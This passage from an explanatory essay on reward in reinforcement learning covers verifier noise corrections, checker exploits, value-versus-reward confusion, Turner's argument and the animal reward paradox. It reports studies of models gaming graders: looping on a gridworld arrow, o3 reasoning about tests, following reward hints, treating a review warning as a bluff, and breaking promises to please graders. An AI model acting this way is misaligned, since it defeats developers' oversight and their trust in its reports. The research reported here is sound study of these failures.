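| Exact pessimistic score | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| Mean minus variance/(2β) | 0.71 | −0.09 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 0 |

With β = 0.1, the variance rule gives a lower score than any of the ten reward models does, which no belief based on those models could justify. With only five reward models, the estimated variance has a typical error of about 71 per cent, so small ensembles give at best a rough estimate of the variance.

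Treating scores as evidence does not by itself require pessimism. A latent-objective maximiser would use the ensemble's mean score, provided the ensemble represented its beliefs well. Hahami and colleagues also derive an opposite formula, in which uncertainty raises the score, from a standard Bayesian account of control. Pessimism is a separate choice, and it is sensible if one expects the policy to exploit the reward models' mistakes.

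It also works only if the reward models make different mistakes. Hahami and colleagues cite findings that ensemble members can fail in the same way, and that taking the lowest score can do worse than taking the mean if the ensemble is small or its members are too alike. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the lowest-score rule to a method that trains the policy on people's choices without a separate reward model. Each policy in an ensemble implies a reward for every answer, and the method uses the lowest of these rewards as its estimate.

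Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report that another kind of caution can backfire. They first trained copies of a language model on preferences, with stronger or weaker pressure to stay close to the original. They then optimised each copy against the mean score of three small reward models. Their measure of damage was 31 for the copy trained under the weakest pressure and 146 for the one under the strongest, which they attribute to the policies exploiting disagreement between the reward models. The evidence is weak because they tested only three settings and average disagreement rose only from 1.80 to 2.09. The gap between score and accuracy was also mostly negative, and the damage measure counted only the cases where it was positive.

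Uncertainty is more useful if the system can act on it by getting more evidence. Hahami and colleagues mention a 2026 method by Xu and colleagues that sends cases to a stronger AI judge when the reward model's uncertainty is high. This is closer than any fixed penalty to how a latent-objective maximiser would behave.

### Correcting for a checker's known errors

Developers often train language models on mathematics and programming with an automatic checker that passes (1) or fails (0) each answer. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) treats the checker's verdict as a noisy observation of a hidden true reward r*.

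Let ρ₀ be the false-pass rate and ρ₁ the false-fail rate (ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ in the earlier discussion of checkers). The average verdict r is then ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁) × r*, as before, and solving for r* gives the corrected reward

r̂ = (r − ρ₀)/(1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁).

With ρ₀ = 0.1 and ρ₁ = 0.2, the reward for a pass becomes 0.9/0.7 = 1.286 and the reward for a fail becomes −0.1/0.7 = −0.143. Right answers then earn 1 on average and wrong answers earn 0, as with the correction by Wang, Liu and Li.

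The correction's effect on training depends on the algorithm. GRPO, a common one, samples several answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The correction only shifts and scales the rewards, so these two steps cancel it completely. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division, so the shift still cancels but the rewards remain 1/0.7 times as large. This restores the strength that the updates lost to noise, without changing their average direction. The added strength matters because the KL penalty does not shrink with the noise. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that, for a fixed penalty, uncorrected noise lowers the accuracy at which training settles.

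El Mansouri and colleagues used these error rates and Dr. GRPO to train two small models on school mathematics problems. Qwen3-0.6B reached 74.3 per cent accuracy with a perfect checker, 69.4 with the noisy one and 71.2 after correction. Llama-3.2-1B reached 65.7, 59.8 and 71.0. The corrected Llama did better than the one with a perfect checker, so the correction must have done something besides removing bias. They suggest that it acted as regularisation. They also tested real reward models, whose error rates they estimated from problems with known answers, and gained up to 6.7 percentage points.

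### An exploit that always passes

The correction assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance of passing. Suppose the policy finds a trick, such as a particular phrase, that makes the checker pass any answer. After correction, the trick earns 1.286 every time, while correct answers that don't use it average 1. The correction raises the trick's advantage from 0.2 to 0.286.

Remeasuring the error rates makes the problem worse. If half of the wrong answers now use the trick, the average false-pass rate is 0.55, so the reward for a pass becomes 0.45/0.25 = 1.8 and the reward for a fail becomes −0.55/0.25 = −2.2.

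| Answer | True reward | Average verdict | Corrected, ρ₀ = 0.1 | Corrected, ρ₀ = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and right | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Honest and wrong | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | −1.8 |
| Wrong, with the trick | 0 | 1 | 1.286 | 1.8 |

The corrected reward for wrong answers still averages zero, but only because large penalties for honest mistakes balance large rewards for cheating. A better observation model would have a separate false-pass rate for each kind of answer. If an answer with the trick passes whether it is right or wrong, passing is no evidence that it is right, and a latent-objective maximiser would ignore the pass.

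Egashira, Vero and colleagues planted such flaws in a checker for decimal arithmetic (*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, 2026). One version passed any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open its answers with it but still reasoned mostly correctly, and its accuracy levelled off below that of normal training. When the word was "python", the model learned to write code and make up its output. *Checking the Checkers* reports final accuracies of 64.3 per cent for "Certainly" and 0.6 per cent for "python", compared with 85.6 per cent with an accurate checker.

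Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to how often the model already produces the rewarded pattern and whether answers with that pattern tend to be better or worse than average. Training collapses when the pattern is common and is associated with worse answers. It tends to plateau when the pattern is associated with better answers, because every answer soon earns the reward, which then no longer distinguishes between them.

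The checker's initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly. In another version, the checker passed answers close to the correct number, and its false-pass rate rose to nearly 1 within about 50 training steps. When the researchers allowed close answers on only one side of the correct number, the checker made fewer errors at the start, but the model ended up worse.

Marking correct answers wrong did less damage. A checker that rejected every answer in English delayed learning, but Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and the other model, OLMo, learned to fool the language detector. Both models could then improve at arithmetic.

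The same thing happens when nobody has sabotaged the checker. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, describes a language model trained against an AI judge that was easily swayed by phrases that sound like the start of an argument. In the end, 94 per cent of the model's outputs were just "Thought Process:". In another study, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

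The survey finds no test of whether the noise corrections work when the policy can learn to trigger a false pass. The corrections failed in an easier case, where the answer key contained the model's own typical mistakes, even though the researchers supplied the true error rates. Retraining a judge on known tricks prevented every collapse caused by false passes in one study, but a new search still found phrases that fooled the retrained judge 9 to 31 per cent of the time.

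Occasionally using an accurate checker helps more. Egashira and colleagues found that using one every tenth step turned most plateaus into delays, though preventing the "python" collapse required using it every second step. The models usually kept the trick and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The flawed checker then passed every answer and so provided no training signal, which left the models learning only from the accurate one.

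### Mistaking long-run value for immediate reward

A reward model can also go wrong even when people judge perfectly and the data are unlimited. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. A helpful assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second.

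The standard way to learn a reward from short clips of behaviour assumes that people compare the rewards collected within each clip. But people also care about where a clip ends, because a good position promises rewards later. Marklund and colleagues suppose that people actually compare

rewards within the clip + V(final state),

where V is the long-run value of a state. They prove that if each comparison is between two single steps from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states, the standard method learns V in place of the reward, up to a constant. This holds in the limit of infinite data, so a large ensemble of reward models that all made the same assumption would agree on the wrong answer.

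Their example has three states. An agent in the common state gets a reward of 0 and, if it tries to leave, has a small chance ε per step of reaching a stepping stone. The stepping stone has a reward of −1. From there the agent can stay or move on to the goal, which has a reward of M and sends it back to the common state. With ε = 0.01 and M = 100, an agent that always moves on earns about 0.97 per step on average:

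| State | True reward | Long-run value (common state set to 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 |
| Stepping stone | −1 | 97 |
| Goal | 100 | 99 |

If a designer uses the values as rewards, the agent can collect 97 per step by staying on the stepping stone forever, compared with about 1.9 by moving on. Its true reward for staying is −1 per step, the worst possible. A much smaller error has the same effect. If the designer gets the other two rewards right but gives the stepping stone 3 instead of −1, the agent collects 3 per step by staying and about 1 by moving on.

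Marklund and colleagues argue that this mistake is dangerous when the agent can't return to the rewarding states often and can easily stay in states that are valuable only as steps towards them. Both conditions held in a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues, in which an agent trained on a learned reward played *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player must climb a ladder on the way to a key, but the agent stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also imagine that people want an AI to shut itself down. If it earned reward for each step towards shutdown, it might keep running so that it could continue taking those steps.

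The judgements in these cases are accurate, but adding them up causes the error. An agent on the stepping stone that chose the next state with the higher score would take 99 over 97 and move to the goal. Uesato and colleagues used human approval in this way. The approval was a judgement of long-term consequences, and the agent maximised it one step at a time.

Another solution is to correct the observation model. *Reward Learning*, Van Roy's lecture notes (2025), describes a method that includes V in the formula for people's choices and learns both the reward and the value from the same data. Marklund and colleagues warn that separating reward and value perfectly may be too difficult, and in their example even a slight mixture of the two keeps the agent on the stepping stone.

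## Do trained agents pursue reward at all?

Most of the robots described so far choose their actions by calculating an expected total, but few trained systems work that way. A learning algorithm adjusts a neural network so that its behaviour earns more reward, and the resulting network is the trained policy. The algorithm uses the reward at every update, but the policy may not need it. If a developer disconnects the reward program after training, the policy will go on acting as before.

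A policy that earns high reward may aim to maximise the reward signal, or it may treat the reward as evidence of what is wanted. It may also have no aim that involves reward, only habits that earned reward in training.

### What a policy-gradient update does

Suppose a policy keeps one adjustable score for each action and turns the scores into probabilities, so that a higher score makes an action more likely. A policy-gradient algorithm changes the score of action a, on average, in proportion to

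π(a) × (r(a) − r̄),

where π(a) is the present probability of the action, r(a) is its reward and r̄ is the average reward under the present policy.

Suppose sweeping brings a reward of 0.8 and covering the camera brings 1. If the office robot does each half the time, r̄ is 0.9 and the push towards covering the camera is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. If it covers the camera only once in a thousand steps, the push is about 0.0002, which is 250 times weaker. This robot has a 61 per cent chance of not covering the camera at all in 500 steps. If it never covers the camera, the reward for covering it has no effect, however large it is.

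The formula does not require the policy to represent reward. The update makes rewarded actions more frequent and strengthens whatever computation in the network produced them.

### Turner's argument

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner (2022) argues that reward "chisels cognitive grooves" into an agent without becoming what the agent wants. A note added in 2023 limits the argument to policy-gradient methods that do not plan with a learned model of the world, such as PPO and REINFORCE.

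Turner calls an agent a *reward optimiser* if it reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. The office robot would qualify if it preferred a reading of 1 on a dirty floor to a clean floor with the reward program disconnected. High reward in training does not show whether an agent is a reward optimiser, because a robot that wants clean floors and a robot that wants high readings both sweep while the camera works.

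Turner imagines a person who presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot is making decisions about rubbish when it is rewarded, so the updates strengthen its ways of recognising and moving rubbish. Later the robot learns what the button does. Pressing it would train the robot to press buttons and neglect rubbish, so a robot that cares about rubbish has a reason to leave the button alone. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, remarks that the robot might still want control of the button to stop anyone from changing its aims. An agent could therefore seize its reward channel without wanting reward.

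Turner argues that training selects for everything that goes along with reward just as strongly as it selects for wanting reward, in response to the common objection that selecting for high reward should produce agents that want it. If an agent gets reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, the same training favours agents that want reward, agents that want to reach the goal and agents that like red things. The theorems that guarantee a reward-maximising policy do not support the objection either, because they apply only if the agent keeps trying every action, and an agent that did so in the real world would soon destroy itself.

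Turner allows for exceptions. Agents may acquire a weak, secondary interest in reward. If an agent already acts because it expects reward, training will strengthen that motive. Training on many unrelated tasks might also favour a reward motive, because such tasks have little in common besides reward. Turner had not yet analysed what happens when the network starts as a pretrained language model. These exceptions matter a great deal for current language models, which are pretrained on text that discusses graders and training, and then trained by reinforcement learning on a huge variety of scored tasks.

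### Does a learner need reward as its measure?

De Font-Reaulx accepts that agents rarely learn to pursue reward itself. On this view, reward is the success metric, or more exactly evidence of one, rather than a target state. This is because an agent that keeps learning needs a common measure to compare known options with untried ones.

This argument works for agents that explore deliberately. But a policy-gradient learner can explore simply because its actions are partly random, without weighing one option against another. Reward then guides the learning system as a whole, but the policy itself does not measure anything. The argument also does not cover systems whose training has ended, which include most language models in use.

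### Wireheading without reward as a goal

The alignment researcher Leo Gao agrees with Turner's main claim but not with the conclusion that wireheading is unlikely. Gao points out that a policy's aims always concern something in the world. One policy might aim at clean floors, and another at a large number in a particular memory register. If the register stores the reward, a learning algorithm that finds the second policy will favour it. The policy would pursue the large number just as strongly if someone disconnected the register from the learning algorithm, so its aim is not reward in any general sense, but it still wireheads.

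According to Gao, how likely this is depends on how widely the algorithm searches, how easily a policy can learn to tamper, and which policies the network learns most easily. The formula above supports Turner on the first factor, because an ordinary policy-gradient algorithm cannot reinforce tampering that the policy never tries.

In the Hear This Idea interview, Michael Cohen expects better algorithms to remove that limit. Turner had compared training to evolution, which selected for reproductive success without producing people who pursue it above all else. Cohen replies that evolution is slow and learns only from lives that people actually live, so it has had no time to adapt anyone to sperm banks. He argues that an algorithm with a model of the world could test its policies in imagined situations and correct them before those situations arose.

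Cohen's main argument is that if an advanced planner earns far more reward than any person could, it is very unlikely to do so without trying. A chess program's only goal may be to win, but an agent that can think of other sources of reward would need a strong built-in bias to stay so single-minded. Suppose a game character has always found a star at the right-hand edge of the screen, and then the star appears on the left. A capable agent should try the star or the edge, see whether reward follows, and revise its guess about which one brings reward.

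Such an agent treats reward as evidence about its goal. But the example assumes that the agent has only a score to learn from. A language model usually gets its task in words, so it could become very good at many tasks by working out what the instructions mean. Experiments are needed to find out whether it also works out what the grader rewards, and whether it follows the instructions or the grader when they conflict.

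An experiment is useful here if the possible answers predict different behaviour. Suppose a model learns that its grader rewards something its developers do not want. An agent that maximises the reward signal will do what the grader rewards. An agent that treats the score as evidence of what its developers want will stop trusting the score. A policy that only repeats trained habits will behave as before.

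### Models that grade their own work

Africa and Ting's self-grading experiments used REINFORCE, one of the algorithms Turner's argument covers. They gave Llama and Mistral three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive, adding single-digit numbers, and summarising a news article in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. The models graded themselves in two conditions. A third, the control condition, had no self-grading and used an outside score as the reward.

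In the control condition, Llama's accuracy on summaries was about 0.20, four times as high as when its own grade was the reward. Self-rewarded grades were far less inflated on film reviews than on summaries, exceeding accuracy by only about 0.20. Africa and Ting suggest that a guaranteed high grade is more attractive when the task is ambiguous. Another, simpler reason is that the excess cannot be larger than 1 minus the accuracy, so there is little room for inflation on a task the model does well.

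The behaviour is what one would expect of a signal maximiser, but habit explains it equally well. If a network writes various grades and receives each grade as its reward, every round of updates will make it write high grades more often, even if it has no information about where the reward comes from. The models were not treating the grade as evidence of a good summary, since a grade that a model chose itself gives it no new information. Distinguishing signal maximising from habit would require telling the trained models that low grades now bring the reward and seeing whether they switch, which Africa and Ting did not do.

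### Language models in gridworlds

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments from 2017, into text. Five of the nine environments have both an observed reward, which is available for training, and a hidden reward, which records whether the agent did what the designer intended. The prompts showed each model the grid, its position and the available actions, but no goal or reward rules. Each model played 100 episodes of up to 50 steps.

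| Environment | Model | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent supervisor | GPT-5-mini | 28.1 | 13.4 |
| Tomato watering | GPT-5-mini | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| Boat race | GPT-5-mini | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Boat race | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.1 | 48.4 |

Çağatan and Zhao describe the gaps in the first two rows as gaming that appears without training on the task. However, the models did not know the reward rules, so the gaps are poor evidence that they wanted reward. In the absent-supervisor environment, a short route crosses a tile that carries a penalty only while a supervisor is present. A signal maximiser that knew this would take the short route only when the supervisor was absent. All four models preferred the short route in both cases.

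Good scores could be accidental too. In an environment with an off switch, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a hidden reward of 41 for not resisting interruption. Its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an item to collect and walked into it.

Çağatan and Zhao then trained four smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. Before training, these models did badly on both scores, with no comparable gap between them. In the boat race, an agent is supposed to complete laps and gets reward for entering arrow tiles in the right direction. Models of every size learned to step back and forth on a single arrow. The two largest earned an observed reward of about 22 this way and a hidden reward near 0. But Qwen3-235B-Thinking had earned 24 by completing laps, so a signal maximiser that knew about both methods would have had no reason to prefer stepping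 back and forth.

Habit best explains these results. The models found the loop almost at once, training reinforced it, and they never tried a full lap. In the absent-supervisor environment, prompts that encouraged exploration changed the models' early behaviour, but the models still settled on the unsafe route. Crediting individual steps more precisely did not help either, because there were no good attempts to credit. Training can reinforce only behaviour that an agent tries, and here this limit kept the models from learning to behave well. Turner relies on the same limit when arguing that agents will not stumble into wireheading.

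The failure was also partly due to misunderstanding. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden reward rose from −9 to 22 without any training.

### Reasoning about the grader

Larger models sometimes reason about their graders. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, 2026) found that OpenAI's o3 did this more over the course of reinforcement learning meant to improve its abilities, before any safety training. The paper defines *metagaming* as reasoning about scoring or oversight that the scenario itself does not mention.

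On tests of alignment, the share of answers in which o3 wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. Metagaming in general also rose on tests of ability. Longer reasoning does not explain the increase, because it also occurred in a test where reasoning stayed about the same length. The model also searched its surroundings for a grader more often.

Thinking about reward did not always change what o3 did. In one test, o3 filled in a survey privately and then had to give a copy to a safety board that could deny it upgrades. As training continued, it considered more and more theories of what would earn reward, but its rate of misaligned actions was about the same at the end as at the start.

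A model may also respond to a grader without writing about it. In a test about falsifying logs, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent of samples between the end of this training and the released version of o3, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether o3 had acquired better motives or had stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader.

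*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the written reasoning mentioned grading. Suppressing the representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5 lowered its training reward and changed its behaviour, though Anthropic reported that the changes were mostly in style and presentation, with no large rise in misbehaviour. This shows that the model's representation of the grader affects its behaviour, but not that the model pursues reward, since an agent that used the grader as a guide to what people want would also have such a representation.

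*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) is designed to distinguish some of these possibilities. A user claims to be one of the model's graders, and a second model reads the first model's private reasoning. The second model records separately whether the reasoning mentions the grader, gives the grader as a reason to answer, or suspects a test.

In the discussion around *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* (2026), a critic also objects that metagaming is nothing special, because any capable language model will try to infer what kind of source its input came from, and a model that recognises a test is just making a good inference. The reply is that the models also adapt to what the grader seems to want. Written reasoning alone can hardly settle this, because a model that seeks the score and a model that is only trying to work out its situation may write similar things.

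### A reward hint against an instruction

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* (2026) reports the experiment closest to Turner's test. The prompt tells a model to output one kind of number, odd or even, but a hint in a grading field indicates that the other kind will earn reward. A late checkpoint of o3 from the same training followed the hint more often than an early checkpoint or the released model did.

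According to the same post, whether the model followed a hint depended on the field's label. It did not follow the hint when the field named a cost or a loss, and it followed hints about a "score" or "grade" more often as training went on. A model that followed hints regardless of the label would not show this pattern. The late checkpoint even worked through a hint written in a notoriously unreadable programming language.

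An agent that reads the score as evidence might follow the hint if it took the hint as a better guide to the user's wishes than the instruction. That is harder to believe given that the late checkpoint sometimes followed the hint even when told in the prompt that doing so would be misaligned. It also sometimes followed the hint after being warned that people would review its reasoning, having persuaded itself that the warning was a bluff. A model that distrusts its prompt this much might also discount the statement about misalignment, so the evidential explanation remains possible, though strained.

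A commenter on the post argues that only a model that more or less seeks reward on the current task would behave like this. A model planning for long-term influence would probably avoid such an obvious exploit, because developers can easily find ways to train it out.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested this more directly by giving models false beliefs about what the grader rewards. They trained each model on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts that described the grader's preferences. The documents never showed an AI acting on those preferences, so the model had no behaviour to copy. A model given the same claims in a prompt might have disbelieved them or recognised a test.

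Their early trials described only one party's preferences, and the results were hard to interpret. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that European law required a certain coding style. It inferred that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. The model treated one party's preference as evidence of another's, much as a latent-objective maximiser treats reward as evidence of success.

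To block this inference, the researchers set two parties against each other. One copy of a model learned that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and that users prefer single ones, and another copy learned the reverse. If R is the share of answers with double quotation marks, the measure of reward-seeking is

logit R(grader prefers double) − logit R(grader prefers single),

where logit R = log(R/(1 − R)). A positive result means that the model sides with the grader. The logarithm keeps the measure sensitive when R is already close to 0 or 1.

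They checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. They had trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right party, except that the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four task sets.

Next they took four checkpoints from o3's capability training and fine-tuned 36 copies of each, to cover three coding habits and every pairing of grader, users, leadership and European law. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the models' tendency to side with the grader grew during training. Their choices changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The growth was clear on two of the four main tests, but results were mixed on the other two.

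Højmark and colleagues also set honesty against finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but needed the tool to complete its coding assignment. This table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

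In log-odds, the gap is about 0.7 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one. Before it saw any of the documents, the late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate, so most of the change came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty. The gap was also much larger for the late checkpoint in a second test, about falsifying reports.

Of the three descriptions, signal maximiser fits these results best. A fixed habit cannot explain them, because the behaviour changed with the belief. An agent that used the score as evidence of its developers' wishes should have sided with the leadership once it knew what the leadership wanted, but the late checkpoint usually did the opposite.

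The fit is imperfect, though, because the models did not always recall both the grader's preferences and the leadership's. In one transcript, the late checkpoint remembered that the grader liked single quotation marks but not that the leadership liked double ones, so it may have been treating the grader's preference as evidence of what everyone preferred. In another, it recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure, but broke its promise anyway because it expected its grade to depend on passing the tests. Højmark and colleagues selected both transcripts as illustrations, so the transcripts do not show how common either pattern is.

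The method also cannot show whether a model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that a model might have related aims, such as wanting each of its individual actions to be reinforced or wanting developers to deploy it whatever reward it gets. The promise experiment is not a version of Turner's test, because breaking the promise both completed the coding task and pleased the grader. The o3 results all come from one training run without safety training, and most come from short programming tasks.

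### Does learning to cheat create an interest in reward?

Højmark and colleagues investigated whether a model that has learned one exploit has learned only that exploit. They used two models that Redwood Research had trained on programming tasks with automatic tests. Both had learned to interfere with the tests instead of solving the tasks. The researchers gave these two models and the original models the same documents about coding style, which did not mention the exploits.

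| Model | Average shift towards the grader, original | Average shift towards the grader, after learning to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The figures are percentage-point changes in how often the models used one particular Python construction on short tasks. A narrow habit of interfering with tests would not lead a model to choose constructions according to what the grader likes, so gpt-oss-120b had apparently acquired a more general tendency to satisfy the grader's preferences. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' claim that a model can learn to treat its evaluator as separate from the task. Kimi K2.5 had changed much less, and Redwood Research had independently formed the impression that the training affected it less deeply.

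Researchers were already concerned about this kind of spread in 2024, when Denison and colleagues at Anthropic investigated whether language models progress from flattery to tampering with their own reward. Højmark and colleagues summarise a later Anthropic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, as finding that rewarding a model for behaviour its developers did not intend can make it misbehave on unrelated prompts. Changing the training prompts so that the rewarded behaviour counts as intended partly prevents this.

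If the wording of the prompt changes what a model learns from the same exploit, then reward does more than strengthen a particular action. But misbehaviour on unrelated prompts is weak evidence that the model pursues reward, because there may be no reward to earn on those prompts. The model may instead have learned a broad habit of breaking rules.

During one stretch of training, o3 came to reason about reward much more often, even though successful reward hacking was very rare in that period. When Schoen and Nitishinskaya ran some of the Anthropic study's tests on o3, they found no misaligned behaviour or reasoning. A model can therefore become preoccupied with its grader without being rewarded much for cheating, and without the broad misbehaviour that Anthropic found.

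## Which reading fits people and animals?

The office robot gets its reward from a program that someone wrote, but an animal receives no reward signal from outside. Juechems and Summerfield (2019), in *Where does value come from?*, call this the *reward paradox*. An animal eating an apple receives only sensations, such as taste, and its brain has to work out how good they are. Reinforcement learning still describes much of animal learning well, so something in the brain presumably serves as reward.

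In the 2026 talk, de Font-Reaulx explains why it is hard to say what plays the part of reward in people and animals. It must be simple enough to be an innate teaching signal, and it must also be what the person or animal is after, because ordinary reinforcement learning uses one number as both the teaching signal and the goal. Sweetness and pain are simple enough, but few people would say that their lives are about them. They might say their lives are about their children or their work, but a newborn's brain has no innate way to detect something like a successful career.

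### Innate signals

*Nativism* identifies reward with signals that evolution built in. High-calorie food, sex and bodily harm trigger these signals without learning, while a $20 note becomes attractive only because it predicts them. The view suits temporal-difference learning, which needs a single number from a stable source. It also has some anatomical support. The hypothalamus, a brain region that monitors needs such as hunger, connects to neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in learning. Some researchers call these neurons the brain's "reward retina".

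De Font-Reaulx objects that nativism turns people into signal maximisers. On that view, science and love are only means to food, sex and safety, and the ideal life is spent pressing a button that sets off the signals. Yet people regard compulsive phone scrolling as a problem, and can sometimes resist it when they think about it.

A nativist can reply that innate rewards include more than food and sex. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) cites evidence that very young children in every culture studied seek closeness, help others, and are often curious even when they gain nothing else by it.

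Innate rewards may also respond to beliefs. Byrnes points out that genes can build a detector for a big spider in plain view, but not for one behind the sofa. If only the visible spider brought negative reward, people would learn to feel better by closing their eyes. He suggests that a learned predictor generalises from the visible spider to the hidden one and triggers real negative reward for both. Compassion for a distant friend would work similarly. Unlike the office robot, which gains by covering its camera, a signal maximiser with this kind of reward would stay frightened with its eyes shut. Caring about unseen things is therefore weak evidence against nativism.

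Things other than reward may also become ends. In a 2005 experiment by Parkinson and colleagues, rats learned that a cue came before sugar water. The researchers then made the sugar water unattractive by pairing it with a drug that causes sickness. The rats still pressed a lever that produced only the cue. Rigoli concludes that the cue had become an end in itself. However, a temporal-difference learner would also press the lever until experience corrected the value it had learned for the cue when the sugar water was still attractive.

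Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility* (a 2026 talk), describes another way innate rewards could lead to new ends. A child finds time with Dad and displays of athleticism innately rewarding, and through them becomes attached to the Detroit Lions football team. The team's fortunes then trigger reward signals themselves. The fan really cares about the team, but if the signals are what count as success, a button that triggered the same signals would be as good as a Lions victory.

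### Progress towards goals

Juechems and Summerfield propose that reward measures progress towards goals. They start from a model of bodily needs called *homeostatically regulated reinforcement learning*, in which the brain represents the body's present state and a desired level, or *setpoint*, for each need. The reward for an action is

distance from the setpoints before the action − distance after it.

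Suppose an animal is three units short of water and one unit short of food. Its straight-line distance from the setpoints is √(3² + 1²) = 3.16. One unit of water reduces the distance to 2.24, a reward of 0.93, while one unit of food reduces it to 3, a reward of 0.16. After the animal has drunk two units, a third gives a reward of 0.41, the same as a unit of food. The reward for water depends on how thirsty the animal is, so a table of fixed rewards for water and food could not represent it.

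On this account, people also form setpoints for things like wealth, health and moral worth. A student decides to become a lawyer and then takes steps toward that goal, which is much easier than comparing every possible future. Juechems and Summerfield also cite a study of New York taxi drivers, who tended to go home once they had earned a certain amount, even on days when customers were plentiful.

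The difficulty is explaining where the goals come from. The usual explanation in reinforcement learning is that people choose goals for the reward they expect, but that is circular if reward is progress towards a goal. Juechems and Summerfield recognise this problem and suggest that simple goals arise from bodily needs and lead to more complex ones, while other goals come from friends and advertising. But they admit that they don't know how people arrive at their goals.

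De Font-Reaulx argues that acquiring a goal is a kind of learning and so needs a standard of success, which goals were supposed to provide. But some learning needs no such standard. Rigoli describes people adopting goals that they see others pursue, which they could do without judging the new goal better than their old ones. Imitation is a weaker explanation when someone becomes a lawyer, finds it disappointing and looks for something better.

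Setpoints don't explain all behaviour either. Hungry animals drink saccharin water, which has no nutritional value, and animals keep eating after researchers put food directly into their stomachs. Juechems and Summerfield accept that liking alone drives some behaviour.

### Evidence of value

According to *evidentialism*, de Font-Reaulx's own view, people and animals learn from innate reward signals, but they pursue basic value, the latent objective that the signals give evidence about. The reward signal from food updates the brain's estimate of how valuable the food is, just as light on the retina updates its estimate of how far away a tree is. The signal can be simple and innate even if the brain also represents the value of theorems and friendships. The phrase "reward retina" arguably suits evidentialism better than nativism, since no animal tries to maximise the light on its retina.

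Evidentialism avoids the objections to the other two views. On this view, love is not a means to a signal, and the button produces only misleading evidence. Goals can change as evidence comes in, because basic value is a fixed standard for comparing them. Reasoning also counts, so reading a calorie label can reduce someone's desire for a doughnut.

The dissertation *The Pursuit of Value* puts this into a broader theory of motivation. De Font-Reaulx argues that rational agents estimate an option's value from evidence, as they would its weight, rather than determining it. He uses the term *conaception* for the capacity that updates desires as perception updates beliefs. He suggests that people have evolved to interpret its signals in ways that steer them towards what is actually good for them. He also argues that reward signals are not the same as pleasure.

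Philosophers have long compared desire to perception. McCormack (2023) uses the name *perceptualism* for the view that a desire represents its object as good in much the same way that perception represents things. McCormack (2022) raises the problem that people typically perceive what is in front of them but desire what might happen. It is hard to see how an experience could depend on something that doesn't exist yet. This is less of a problem for evidentialism, because the reward signal comes from food that someone is already eating, and only the resulting desire is about the future.

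A more serious difference is that people can check their estimate of a tree's distance by walking to it, but they can check an estimate of basic value only against further signals, their own reasoning and the opinions of other people, who formed those opinions in the same way. If the signals are the only connection people have to basic value, a person could be wrong about what is good and never receive any evidence of it, as the mirror-image worlds of Everitt and colleagues illustrate.

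### What are the estimates about?

That worry applies only if there is something to be wrong about. De Font-Reaulx's example of Kurt, who pursues holiness, shows that an estimate can guide someone even if it corresponds to nothing in the world, but it does not show what would make the estimate correct.

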